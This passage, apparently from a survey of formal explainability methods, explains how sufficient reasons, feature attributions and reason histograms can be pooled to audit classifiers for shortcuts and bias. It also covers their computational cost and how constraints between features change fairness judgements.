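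The mean attribution lies between the share of decisions that depend on the feature and the share with at least one reason that contains it. A decision that depends on the feature contributes 1 to the mean, a decision with no reason containing it contributes 0, and the rest fall in between. The pooled share doesn't have these limits, because each decision counts once for every reason it has. If nine applicants each had {G, M} as their only reason and a tenth had 991 reasons without M, the pooled share would be 0.9%, even though nine of the ten decisions depend on M.

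The mean can also change when nothing about M has changed. Suppose the college accepts either of two exams, and the three men in the middle row passed both. Each now has three reasons instead of two, so M's attribution drops to 1/3 for them and the mean drops to 30%. The 20% and 50% figures don't change. An auditor asking about discrimination probably wants the 20%, and one looking for a way to game the classifier wants the 50%. The mean is harder to connect to a practical question, but it is convenient for ranking a long list of features before looking at any of them closely.

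### Counting whole reasons

An auditor can count how many instances each reason applies to instead of scoring features. For the ten applicants, {G, E} applies to eight and {G, M} to five. This histogram keeps the features of each reason together. The counts add up to 13 because both reasons apply to three of the applicants.

It can also correct much of the error from computing only one reason per instance. A sufficient reason guarantees the class for every input that shares its feature values, and it stays minimal for all of those inputs. So once the software has found {G, M} for one of the two men who failed the exam, it can assign that reason to every male applicant with good grades without calling the solver again. One arbitrary reason per applicant then yields the complete histogram, regardless of search order. This doesn't recover a reason that the search never finds. Without those two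 men, the search might return {G, E} for everyone and miss {G, M}.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, build histograms of this kind for image classifiers, using concepts such as "harbour" instead of pixels. In this setting, a reason found for one image does not automatically hold for another, because the software erases concepts from each image's own internal representation. Their algorithm therefore collects the reasons found for all the images, tests each reason on every other image, and trims any that are larger than necessary. To check whether a histogram describes more than one sample, they split the images in two and measure how much the most frequent reasons in each half overlap.

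A histogram with thousands of distinct reasons needs shortening. One common method is greedy coverage, which repeatedly chooses the reason that applies to the most instances not yet covered. The resulting list always covers at least 63% as many instances as the best possible list of the same length. For the applicants, the method first picks {G, E}, which covers eight people, and then {G, M}, which covers the remaining two.

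The order of the list can be misleading. {G, M} applies to five people but is credited with only two, because {G, E} already covered the other three. If the auditor stops at 80% coverage, the list contains only {G, E} and the classifier looks fair. An auditor who sets a coverage target chooses to ignore the remaining cases, which is where a rare shortcut would be.

### Grouping similar instances

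Clustering groups decisions with similar explanations instead of forcing them all into one summary. Each applicant has a list of attributions, in the order G, E, M: (1, 1, 0) for the first five, (1, 1/2, 1/2) for the next three and (1, 0, 1) for the last two. A clustering algorithm would separate these three types, and the group of two would stand out as people whose admission required them to be male. Real data is messier, and the auditor has to choose a measure of similarity and a number of clusters. In a dataset of thousands, a group of two could easily end up inside a larger cluster.

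Another approach computes one explanation for a whole group. The ten applicants have no sufficient reason in common, because they share only good grades and not coming from a rich hometown, which together do not guarantee admission. *Abductive Explanations for Groups of Similar Samples*, an anonymous and undated paper, relaxes this requirement when features are numerical. Its method takes the average member of the group and sets an interval around each of that member's values, with a width proportional to the spread within the group. It then finds a minimal set of features that guarantees the class as long as their values stay inside the intervals.

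In tests on small neural networks, this was about ten times faster than listing every member's reasons and averaging the attributions, and the time did not grow with the size of the group. The loss of accuracy was often small. On a dataset of wines, the group's ranking of features had an average correlation of about 0.82 with the members' own rankings, compared with 0.85 for the full average. But the group explanations were not formally valid for every member, because the members varied by more than the widest intervals for which the software could still find a reason. Averaging also makes little sense for yes-or-no features, since the average of the ten applicants, for example, is half male and passed 80% of an exam.

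### Global methods without the guarantee

Most tools for summarising a model start from explanations that come without proof. The usual summary of SHAP is the mean absolute value of each feature's scores. If all sixteen kinds of applicant are equally likely in the background data, the mean absolute value over the ten admissions is 0.093 for M and 0.048 for R. R appears in none of the reasons for these decisions, but it gets a score because the lack of a rich hometown made each admission a little less likely than average. If the signs are kept, M's values partly cancel, because being female counts slightly against the first five applicants. M's average falls to 0.035, while R's is −0.048. An auditor who ranked features by the size of the signed average would put hometown ahead of sex.

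LIME includes a procedure called submodular pick, which selects a few instances for a person to read. It weights each feature by its importance across the dataset, then greedily chooses instances whose explanations together cover as much weight as possible. If it used formal attributions instead of LIME's scores and could select only one applicant, it would choose a man who passed the exam, because G, E and M all appear in his explanation. His admission does not depend on his sex. Adding the two men whose admissions do depend on their sex would not increase the weight covered, because their explanations contain no new features.

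The rules that Anchors produces look much more like sufficient reasons. Anchors builds a rule condition by condition and accepts it when nearly all of a sample of inputs that satisfy it get the same class. In *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022) searched for exceptions elsewhere in the feature space. On a census dataset, they found exceptions to about 87% of the rules from Anchors and 97.4% of those from a rival method that checks its rules only against the database. Their search was heuristic, so the true figures could be higher. However, some of the exceptions may be combinations of values that never occur, and Anchors rules are only meant to hold with high probability.

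Redundancy is arguably the worse problem for pooling. Geng and colleagues found that rules from Anchors almost always contained unnecessary conditions. The theorem that a classifier depends on every feature in a sufficient reason holds only when the reason is minimal, so a protected feature can appear in one of these rules even if the classifier does not depend on it.

Several methods compress a large collection of local explanations into a short one:

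- *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) merges similar rules pair by pair, and reduced about 600 rules to about 50 with comparable fidelity, meaning agreement with the model's predictions.
- *CFIRE* (2025) builds a set of rules from feature attributions.
- *ExplainReduce* (2025) keeps a small subset of simple local models, which covers about as many instances as the full set.
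- *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) applies the idea to language models that grade text, and joins the concepts for and against each verdict in a graph.

High fidelity is weak evidence that no shortcut exists. A summary that omits a shortcut affecting 1% of inputs can still match the model's output on the other 99%.

A statistical summary of formal reasons does not preserve their guarantee. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, explain a simple, linear network that sorts scientific papers by topic, using the words in each paper and in the papers linked to it by citations. They compute one reason per paper, with a guarantee that covers removing words but not adding new ones. They record which words appear in each reason and at what distance in the citation graph,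 then train a decision tree to predict the network's output from that record. On the Cora dataset, the tree's 77 rules matched the network on 90.7% of test papers, and the ten broadest rules covered 79.8% of all papers. A competing method needed 318 rules and matched the network on 78.6%.

As Cavalcante and Rocha acknowledge, the resulting rules have no formal guarantee of their own. The fidelity figure also probably overstates how closely they match the network. The tree predicts the topic from the words in a paper's explanation, which the software could compute only after it had the network's answer. Matching the network from the paper's raw words would be a harder test.

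For images, spectral relevance analysis computes a heatmap for each picture of a class, shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and groups those with similar patterns, so that a person can inspect a few examples from each group. If the heatmaps in one group highlight a signature in the bottom corner, the classifier may be using the signature as a shortcut. Grouping can reveal a shortcut that an average heatmap would hide, particularly if it always appears in the same place. It does not show that the signature is enough for the label, or that the label would change without it, so each suspected shortcut needs a further test.

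### What an average hides

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 X-rays, and for ten of them the metal token is the only sufficient reason for a diagnosis of pneumonia. The token's mean attribution is 1%. A faint mark on the lung that appears in one of every 99 reasons for each of the other 990 X-rays also has a mean attribution of 1%, though it may never decide a diagnosis. Reporting the number of X-rays in which each feature has an attribution of 1 would distinguish them, since that number is ten for the token and zero for the mark.

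An average can describe even a small group poorly. In the tests of group explanations on a dataset of glass samples, the exact mean of the members' attributions had an average rank correlation of only 0.56 with the members' individual attributions.

Scores for single features also lose track of which features work together, and this happens before any averaging over instances. Imagine two models that diagnose pneumonia from four yes-or-no features. A and B are marks left by the scanner, and C and D are signs in the lungs. For a patient with all four, the reasons are:

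| Model | Sufficient reasons | Attribution to each feature | Does the diagnosis depend on the scanner marks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | {A, B}, {C, D} | 1/2 | No |
| Second | {A, C}, {B, D} | 1/2 | Yes |

In the first model, the signs in the lungs are enough for the diagnosis, so removing both scanner marks doesn't change it. In the second, every reason includes a scanner mark, and removing both changes the diagnosis. All four features have the same formal feature attribution, size-weighted attribution and responsibility in both models. If every patient were like this one, averaging these scores over a million patients would not distinguish the models. The share of decisions in which every reason includes a scanner mark would distinguish them, since it would be 0% for the first model and 100% for the second.

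## Can sufficient reasons be computed for a whole dataset?

All of these summaries start from a list of reasons, which can take a lot of computation to produce. The total number of solver queries is the number needed for one reason, times the number of reasons computed for each decision, times the number of instances in the dataset. The deletion procedure makes one query per feature, so a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit takes 784 queries for one reason, and 10,000 such images take 7.84 million at one reason each. An auditor can spread the images over many machines, because each one is a separate problem. Whether the whole computation is feasible depends mostly on how hard a single query is, which varies enormously between types of model.

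### Which models are easy

A query tests whether any input that keeps the fixed values gets a different class. For a decision tree, a program can answer it by checking whether any branch that ends in another class is compatible with the fixed values. This takes time proportional to the size of the tree, so computing one reason for each instance is practical even for a large dataset.

Explanations are just as easy to compute for a classifier compiled into a suitable logical circuit, since computing Darwiche and Hirth's complete reason then takes time proportional to the circuit's size. However, the circuit can be exponentially larger than the original model.

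Finding a sufficient reason is easy for a single tree, but random forests and boosted trees combine the outputs of many. A counterexample has to follow compatible branches in all of them at once, and each extra tree multiplies the possible combinations. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) lists random forests and neural networks among the models for which finding even one reason is computationally hard.

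Most of the neural networks in this literature use ReLU units, which pass on a positive signal and turn a negative one into zero. If we knew which units were passing their signal on, the network would reduce to a linear formula and the query would be easy. With k undecided units, there are up to 2ᵏ on/off patterns to consider. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) cites proofs that such queries are NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Solvers first compute rough bounds on the network's outputs. If the bounds don't settle the query, the solver picks an undecided unit, splits the query into two smaller problems, one with the unit on and one with it off, and repeats.

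### Listing all the reasons for one decision

Formal feature attribution needs every reason for a decision, and rerunning the deletion procedure in different orders would keep finding the same ones. Yu and colleagues use the hitting-set relation between sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations to direct the search towards new ones. Their algorithm keeps a list of each kind, both empty at first, and repeats these steps:

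1. Choose a minimal set of features Y that shares a feature with every sufficient reason found so far and is not yet on the contrastive list. If there is none, stop.
2. Ask the solver whether changing only features in Y can change the decision.
3. If it can, add Y to the contrastive list.
4. If it can't, the features outside Y guarantee the decision. Shrink them to a sufficient reason by deletion, and add that to the other list.

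For Lisa, who has good grades, an exam pass and a rich hometown, the search can go like this:

| Y | Can changing Y change the decision? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| { } | No | Sufficient reason {G, R} |
| {R} | No | Sufficient reason {G, E} |
| {G} | Yes | Contrastive explanation {G} |
| {E, R} | Yes | Contrastive explanation {E, R} |

Each round adds a new entry to one of the two lists. A set that passes step 2 needs no shrinking, because removing any feature would make it miss a known sufficient reason, and that reason would then guarantee the decision. A reason found in step 4 can't already be on the list, because it shares no feature with Y, while every listed reason shares at least one. When step 1 runs out of candidates, both lists are complete.

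The number of rounds therefore equals the total number of explanations of both kinds, which can be huge. Twenty contrastive explanations with two features each and no features in common produce 2²⁰ sufficient reasons, over a million, because each reason takes one feature from every pair. Yu and colleagues prove that computing the attribution is hard even given the full list of contrastive explanations. If each explanation has two features, we can draw the features as the nodes of a graph and the explanations as its edges. The sufficient reasons are then the minimal sets of nodes that touch every edge, and counting those sets is #P-hard. Computer scientists regard #P-hardness as stronger evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness.

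Their 2023 tests used boosted models with 25 to 40 trees per class. The inputs were short texts and images shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels, because the full-size images were too hard. The fastest method took 54 minutes on average to find every reason for a decision, ranging from two seconds to eight hours. At that rate, 10,000 decisions would take one processor about a year.

An auditor who already suspects particular features can avoid nearly all of this computation. Fixing every other feature and querying the solver once shows whether protected features alone could change a decision. One query per instance gives the exact share of biased decisions, such as the 20% for the ten admitted applicants when sex is the only suspected feature. Enumerating sufficient reasons is worthwhile mainly when the auditor doesn't know what to look for.

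### Stopping early

The enumeration can stop at any time, and everything on the lists by then is correct. A feature with a positive score is in at least one reason, though the score may be too high or too low. A feature with a score of zero may still be in a reason that hasn't been found. If the search for Lisa stops after the first round, her hometown scores 1 and her exam result 0, though both should score 1/2.

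The algorithm above searches for contrastive explanations and finds sufficient reasons along the way. The early reasons tend to vary widely, so they give good first estimates. Swapping the two roles makes the early reasons less varied but cuts the average running time from more than five hours to 54 minutes. Yu and colleagues start with the original version and switch to the swapped one when recent sufficient reasons are at least twice as large as recent contrastive explanations, or when the size of the contrastive explanations stabilizes. This combination took 58 minutes.

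They measured error by summing each feature's difference from its exact score. Aiming for contrastive explanations gave the smaller error for roughly the first 4% of the slowest method's running time, and the swapped version gave the smaller error after that. The switching method stayed close to the better of the two. They rescaled the errors for each decision to run from 0 to 1, so the curves show which method converges faster, but not how far off a feature's score is likely to be after ten minutes.

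### Reasons that hold only near the input

For image networks, researchers mostly use a weaker guarantee. A distance-restricted reason guarantees the decision only for inputs within a chosen distance ε of the instance, which usually means no free pixel may change by more than ε. A counterexample is then an adversarial example, a slightly altered input that changes the model's answer, and many existing tools search for these.

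*Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) illustrates the difference with a classifier that outputs 1 when x₁ lies between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃. With no limit on changes to the input (1, 1, 1), the only sufficient reason contains all three features. If the changes may add up to at most 1, fixing x₁ is enough, because 4x₁ stays at 4 and x₂ + x₃ can't exceed 3. The explanation then omits x₂ and x₃, although the classifier depends on both. The paper also shows that the hitting-set relation still holds under the restriction, so the same enumeration works.

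If a distance-restricted reason contains a suspect feature, the model still must depend on that feature. The proof for unrestricted reasons also works here. It takes a counterexample and restores the suspect feature to its original value, which only brings the point closer to the instance, so the counterexample and the restored point both lie within ε.

Finding no suspect means much less than before. Boumazouza and colleagues set ε to 0.05 for digits. If black is 0 and white is 1, no query within that distance can add a white signature to a dark background or erase one. A reason also no longer applies to other images that share its pixel values, so the auditor can't use it to fill in a histogram without further queries. And if no input within ε changes the decision, the only reason is the empty set, and the image contributes nothing to the pool.

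### Making networks affordable

Bassan and colleagues shrink the network before querying it. They merge neurons that behave similarly and track the error this causes, so the smaller network gives a range of scores for each class that is certain to contain the original network's score. If the range for the predicted class lies above all the others, the fixed features are sufficient for the original network too.

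If the ranges overlap, the merging may be to blame. The algorithm takes an input on which the small network seems to fail and runs it through the original. If the original also changes its answer, the feature under test has to stay in the explanation. Otherwise the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. Their toy example has three input features and three hidden neurons, and it predicts class 2:

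| Features fixed | Hidden neurons merged | Class 1 score | Class 2 score | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | All three | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | Sufficient |
| 3 | All three | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | Undecided |
| 3 | Two | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | Sufficient |

The method finds the same final explanation as ordinary deletion, but it cut the computing time by 41% for digits, 36% for CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and 56% for traffic signs. Sampling methods can be much faster, but for digits, only 25% of the explanations from Anchors and 22% of those from sufficient input subsets, another heuristic, were sufficient within the chosen distance.

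Making fewer queries also saves time. The method in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) needs only one query per explanation, although its run time grows more steeply than deletion's as networks get deeper. For ordinary reasons, testing each feature separately and dropping every one that passes can remove too many features. For example, either Lisa's exam result or her hometown can be dropped, but not both.

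Boumazouza and colleagues avoid this problem by using bounds that can be summed across features. For each rival class, they compute how far it trails the predicted class and the most that each feature could contribute to closing the gap. Suppose a rival trails by 10 and three features could contribute at most 3, 4 and 5. The program can free the first two at once, because the rival would still trail by at least 3, but it can't also free the third, because the total of 12 would exceed the gap. It then recomputes the bounds, which are tighter now that fewer features are undecided, and looks for another batch to free.

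The bounds are conservative, so the result is sufficient but may contain features that an exact solver could remove. For one traffic-sign network, this method took 7.4 seconds and left 322 features, while VeriX+, the leading method based on an exact solver, took 185 seconds and left 338. For another, the faster method left 333 features and VeriX+ left 313. The theorem about dependence requires a minimal reason, so an auditor has to finish with the exact solver before treating any of these features as evidence, which raises the total time for the first network to 138 seconds.

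*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) includes the largest network here, with 230,000 ReLU units. The solver had 60 seconds per query and often ran out of time, and the standard procedure keeps a feature whenever that happens. For digits, it kept 452 of the 784 pixels on average. It found no counterexample for any of them and kept them all because of time-outs, so the explanation is not evidence that the network depends on any of those pixels.

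Their alternative marks an unresolved pixel as unknown and leaves it free for the rest of the search, which makes counterexamples easier to find. On average, 207 pixels came with a counterexample and 249 remained unknown. This doesn't quite prove that the network depends on the 207, because changes to the unknown pixels might have been enough to change the class. An auditor can check a pixel by restoring its original value in the counterexample and rerunning the network. If the original class returns, the network depends on that pixel.

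| Source | Images | Standard method, per image | Faster method, per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bassan and colleagues | Digits | 3.5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Bassan and colleagues | Traffic signs | 6.5 hours | 2.8 hours |
| De Palma and colleagues | Digits | 4.0 hours | 1.2 hours |
| De Palma and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 7.1 hours | 1.8 hours |

The table is only a guide to orders of magnitude, because the networks, distances and machines differ and the last two rows are averages over just three images each. Computing one explanation for each of 10,000 digits would take two weeks on one machine at the fastest rate in the table. Doing the same for 10,000 traffic signs would take more than three years, and listing every reason for each image is infeasible.

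### Reasons that usually hold

A probabilistic reason only has to make the decision likely. At least a threshold share of the inputs that match the instance on the chosen features must get the same class. In *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023) report that these explanations were one third to two thirds shorter than ordinary ones for networks whose weights and signals take only two values.

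This brevity is a problem for shortcut detection because features that rarely affect the decision drop out, including rarely used shortcuts. Seven of the eight kinds of college applicant with good grades get in, so if all sixteen kinds are equally likely, good grades alone give an 87.5% chance of admission. At a threshold of 80%, {G} is a probabilistic reason for every admission, and an auditor could explain all of them without mentioning sex or hometown. If the probabilities are exact, a suspect feature that does appear in a reason still proves that the classifier depends on it, because fixing a feature that the classifier ignores could not have raised the probability.

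These reasons are also harder to compute, because fixing one more feature can lower the probability. An applicant with good grades is admitted with probability 7/8, but an applicant with good grades who is not male is admitted with probability only 3/4, so {G} passes the 80% threshold and {G, M} fails it. A program may therefore have to check all subsets of a set to be sure that the set is minimal. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva instead accept sets from which no single feature can be removed. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) shows that finding such a set takes polynomial time for decision trees and several kinds of compiled circuit. For decision trees, 99.8% of the sets found this way were fully minimal.

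### Reasons from recorded predictions alone

An auditor who has only a file of inputs and predictions can use sample-based reasons. A sample-based reason for a decision is a minimal set of feature values such that every recorded instance with those values received that decision. The guarantee doesn't extend to instances outside the file.

The five college records discussed earlier show how sample-based reasons can mislead. All five applicants passed the exam, but only one, a woman, had good grades and got in. The four rejected applicants covered every combination of sex and hometown. Good grades are a sample-based reason for admission, though the classifier rejects Nancy, who has them. Being male is a sample-based reason for rejection, because the college rejected both men in the file. Bob is male and has good grades, so he has sample-based reasons for both admission and rejection. The records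 are equally consistent with a classifier that ignores sex, so pooling these reasons could wrongly flag such a classifier as relying on sex.

Mencía, Béjar and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Explanations by Consensus*, identify the sample-based explanations that avoid this problem. They first treat each record as a rule that fixes every feature. If rules for the same class cover all possible values of one feature, and their other conditions are compatible, they can be merged into one rule that omits that feature. Two of the rejected applicants differ only in sex, so bad grades, an exam pass and a modest hometown guarantee rejection for either sex. The other two give the same rule for a rich hometown. Merging these two rules leaves {G=0, E=1}.

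A set of feature values can arise in this way exactly when the sample contains every point of the feature space that matches it, all with the same class. The set {G=0, E=1} leaves two yes-or-no features free, so it matches four points, and all four are in the file. No new record can invalidate such an explanation, because every matching point is already recorded. Any other sample-based explanation has at least one unrecorded match, and a new record could give that point a different class. This leads to Mencía and colleagues' theorem that these are the only sample-based explanations that stay valid however the sample grows, and the only ones that hold for every classifier consistent with the records.

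They also take little computation to list. Every such explanation has a witness, a record that agrees with the explained instance on the explanation's features and differs on all the others. For the rejected applicant who is neither male nor from a rich hometown, the witness for {G, E} is the man from a rich hometown. A program only has to compare the instance with each record, note where they agree, and count the matches. An instance can't have more of these explanations than there are records.

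These explanations tend to be large, because leaving out k yes-or-no features requires 2ᵏ records that match on all the other features. In a dataset of 59 animals with 16 features, the smallest explanation contained 15 features on average. In a dataset of 3,196 chess positions, it contained 34 of 36. It shrank to about two of six features only in a dataset of cars that included all 1,728 possible combinations. The method is unworkable for images, because freeing just 20 black-or-white pixels would require over a million images that are identical everywhere else.

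These explanations can contain features that the model ignores. A classifier that used only grades would have produced the same five records, yet the explanation {G, E} includes the exam result. Contrastive explanations from records are more useful here, because two recorded instances with different classes prove that changing the features that differ between them can change the decision. If the two instances differ in only one feature, the model depends on that feature.

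Mencía and colleagues extend this to pairs that differ in several features. If a pair differs on exactly one of the features in one of their explanations, that feature is in a true sufficient reason. This is because the explanation contains a true sufficient reason, which must include at least one feature on which the pair differs, and the explanation has only one. In the chess data, pairs that differ in one feature proved dependence for 32% of positions, and the extended rule found further features for 28%. Auditors can fill in missing records if they can query the model. Otherwise they have to wait for cases to arrive, and some combinations of values may never occur.

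## What changes when features depend on one another?

Some combinations of feature values are missing from a dataset because no such case has come up yet, while others cannot occur. For example, a one-hot encoding represents the month as twelve yes-or-no features, one per month. Those features have 4,096 combinations, but only twelve stand for a month. A sufficient reason normally has to guarantee the decision for the other 4,084 as well. A constraint is a rule that excludes some combinations. Leaving constraints out of an audit can make a fair decision look unfair or an unfair one look fair.

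### A false alarm and a missed case

Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, imagine a model that awards an employee a bonus when

**(m ∧ g) ∨ (f ∧ g)**

holds, where m means male, f means female and g means that the employee met their goals. The example assumes that every employee is either male or female, and not both. Over the full feature space, a man who met his goals has one sufficient reason for his bonus, {m, g}. Dropping m would allow an employee who is neither male nor female, and the formula gives that employee nothing. Since the only reason contains a protected feature, the bonus counts as biased. But no such employee exists, and without them the formula reduces to g.

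The opposite error appears in a rule for an adoption agency. The agency records whether the child is of the same race as the first parent (s₁), whether the child is of the same race as the second (s₂), and whether the parents are of the same race as each other (s). The example treats matching the child's race as legitimate and protects s, because using it could discriminate against mixed-race couples. The rule approves a family when (s₁ ∧ s₂) ∨ (¬s₁ ∧ ¬s₂ ∧ s) holds. If any two of the features are true, the third must be true as well, which leaves five possible families:

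| s₁ | s₂ | s | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | reject |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | reject |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | reject |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | approve |

The decision always equals s, so the agency approves every same-race couple and rejects every mixed-race one. Yet over the full feature space, the only sufficient reason for the last approval is {s₁, s₂}, which contains no protected feature. An audit of that decision would therefore miss the problem, but an audit of the whole classifier would reveal it, because the first and fourth families differ only in s.

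### Reasons under constraints

Write 𝒞 for the constraints and 𝔽[𝒞] for the points of the feature space that satisfy them. A set X of features is now enough for the decision c on the instance v if

$$\forall \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}[\mathcal{C}].\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in X} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \rightarrow (\kappa(\mathbf{x}) = c)$$

The only change is that x ranges over points that satisfy the constraints, so a program can use the same algorithms and add the constraints to each solver query. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) prove in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* that the hitting-set relation between reasons and contrastive explanations still holds. They also prove that every ordinary reason contains a constrained one, so adding constraints never makes the shortest reason longer.

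This definition clears the bonus rule, because {g} becomes the only reason for the man's bonus. It does not yet expose the adoption rule, because {s₁, s₂} is still a sufficient reason for the last family, even though {s} is now one as well.

Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, choose between such reasons by their coverage, the set of possible instances to which each applies. They discard a reason if another reason for the same decision covers everything it covers and more. Cooper and Bousdira adopt this condition, which leaves {s} as the only reason, because {s} applies to both approved families and {s₁, s₂} applies only to the last one.

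Redundant reasons can badly distort a pooled score. Cooper and Amgoud describe a classifier that copies a single feature, under a constraint that makes this feature true exactly when enough of the others are. Suppose there are 20 other features, the constraint requires at least ten of them to be true, and all 20 are. The decision then has 184,757 reasons, because the copied feature alone is a reason and so is every set of ten others. The copied feature gets a formal feature attribution of about 0.0005%, while each of the others gets about 50%. With the coverage condition, the copied feature is the only reason and gets 100%.

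The reason that covers the most cases is sometimes not the shortest. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, explain a decision tree's prediction for a patient with a head injury. They find two reasons that are each enough for the prediction. Both include the patient's motor response and pupils, but one adds that the patient is in age group 1, and the other that the patient is not in age group 6 or 7. Gorji and Rubin return both reasons, while the coverage condition keeps only the second, which is longer but applies to more patients.

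Comparing coverage also makes the computation harder. Checking that a set of features is sufficient is coNP-complete, a kind of problem solvers are built for. Cooper and Amgoud prove that checking whether another explanation has broader coverage is complete for a class one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. Even a program that could answer every sufficiency query instantly would probably need exponential time for this check in the worst case.

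### What a suspect feature no longer proves

When every combination of feature values is possible, a classifier depends on every feature in its sufficient reasons. This theorem can fail when constraints rule out some combinations. Suppose that everyone from a rich hometown (R) passes the college's entrance exam (E), and that the college admits applicants who have good grades (G) and pass the exam, regardless of hometown. For an applicant with all three features, {G, R} is now sufficient because R guarantees E, and it is also minimal.

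In the earlier proof, changing only the protected features of a rejected applicant produced an admitted one. Here the rejected applicant has good grades, failed the exam and comes from a modest town. Changing the hometown would produce an applicant from a rich town who failed the exam, which the constraint rules out.

Coverage helps in this case, because {G, E} covers every applicant that {G, R} covers and some others, so {G, R} drops out. But if only people from rich hometowns pass the exam, the two reasons cover exactly the same applicants. Both then remain, and R appears in the reasons for a classifier's decisions even though the classifier never uses it.

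### Three definitions of a fair classifier

Cooper and Bousdira call a reason fair if it contains no protected feature, and a decision unfair if it has no fair reason. A decision can be unfair in this sense even when no comparison between two people could prove it. Suppose that only women may take a three-month parental leave, and that a company gives bonuses only to men. The company refuses a bonus to a woman who has taken the leave. No man could match her in everything but sex, so there is nobody to compare her with. The decision is still unfair because its only reason is that she is female. Having taken the leave is also sufficient for refusal, but it doesn't count as a reason because it covers fewer women.

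For a whole classifier, they compare three definitions:

- Universal fairness: every reason for every decision is fair.
- Existential fairness: every decision has at least one fair reason.
- Constrained unawareness: two possible people who differ only in protected features always get the same decision.

Universal fairness implies existential fairness, which implies constrained unawareness. If no constraint links protected features to unprotected ones, all three are equivalent.

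A rule about working from home shows how weak unawareness can be. The company allows it for anyone who has recently taken parental leave, except part-time employees who took leave both before and after the birth. The rule never mentions sex, but company policy requires women who give birth to take both leaves, and part-time men cannot take both. As a result, no part-time woman may work from home, while a part-time man who has taken either leave may. The only reason for refusing a part-time woman who took both leaves is that she is female and works part-time.

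| Rule | Constrained unawareness | Existential fairness | Universal fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adoption if the child matches at least one parent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adoption if the child matches both parents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Working from home | Yes | No | No |
| Original adoption rule | No | No | No |

The third rule in the table also excludes every mixed-race couple, because a child cannot match two parents who don't match each other. Each rejection has a fair reason, such as not matching the first parent, but for a mixed-race couple {s} is also a sufficient reason. Cooper and Bousdira leave the choice between existential and universal fairness to the application. They point out that universal fairness can be too strict, because if a protected feature always equals an unprotected one, any classifier that uses the unprotected feature has unfair reasons.

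Constrained unawareness takes the least computation to test, since a solver can search for a violating pair in one query. It can differ from existential fairness only for people whose unprotected features reveal a protected one, so an auditor can limit the harder test, existential fairness, to those people.

### Proxies

A proxy is an unprotected feature that reveals a protected one, at least in some context. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, define this in terms of constraints. Feature q is a proxy for the protected feature p if there is a context, meaning a condition that mentions neither feature, such that:

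- the constraints and the context leave the value of p open;
- adding a particular value of q settles it;
- at least one possible individual fits the context and has that value of q.

In a German dataset of credit applicants, for example, none of the applicants for car loans were single women. Any of these applicants who is single must therefore be a man. Marital status is a proxy for sex among car-loan applicants, though it may not indicate the sex of people who borrow for other purposes.

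Sonna and Grastien prove that whenever the constraints allow a proxy, two classifiers can agree on every possible individual although only one of them is biased in the ordinary sense. The proof constructs the pair:

1. Take a possible individual x for whom q reveals p, such as a single man who wants a car loan.
2. Change only p. The result, x′, is a single woman who wants a car loan, and she violates the constraint.
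3. Take any unbiased classifier and reverse its decision on x′ alone.

The new classifier is biased because it treats x and x′ differently, and they differ only in sex. Yet it gives every possible applicant the same decision as before. Whether a classifier counts as biased can therefore depend entirely on how it treats an applicant who could not exist.

Sonna and Grastien respond by widening the definition of bias. They count a reason as a factor of proxy discrimination if it omits the protected feature but every possible person it covers has the same value of that feature. One applicant, Yahya, gets a good credit score for a reason that includes being single and wanting a car. Under their constraint, any single person who wants a car is a man, so the reason covers only men. They conclude that the decision about Yahya is biased, but their definition requires every reason for the decision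 to be biased, and they give only one.

This decision does not seem to wrong anyone. Yahya's reason holds over the full feature space, so a single woman with the same record would get the same score if she applied. Sonna and Grastien go on to judge the decision fair, because a matching reason gives women who are not single a good score too. The constraint is also doubtful, since single women do buy cars, even though none in this dataset borrowed for one.

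### When a marker always accompanies a disease

The same problem affects spurious correlations. Suppose a model diagnoses a disease from two yes-or-no features, a sign of disease in the lungs (D) and a mark left by the scanner (T), and that every patient has either both or neither. Exactly four classifiers diagnose the disease in patients who have both features and not in those who have neither.

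| Classifier | All inputs: patient with both | All inputs: patient with neither | Realistic inputs: either patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | {D} | {D} | {D}, {T} |
| T | {T} | {T} | {D}, {T} |
| D ∧ T | {D, T} | {D}, {T} | {D}, {T} |
| D ∨ T | {D}, {T} | {D, T} | {D}, {T} |

If reasons only have to hold for realistic inputs, the four classifiers have identical reasons, and D and T each get an attribution of 1/2. Coverage cannot separate D from T, because {D} and {T} apply to the same patients, and pooling more patients would not help. Gorji and Rubin require this of any sensible definition, arguing that two classifiers that agree on every permitted input should have the same reasons.

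Reasons over the full feature space distinguish all four classifiers. But the evidence is how each one classifies a patient with the mark and no disease, or with the disease and no mark, and the hospital has never seen either kind of patient.

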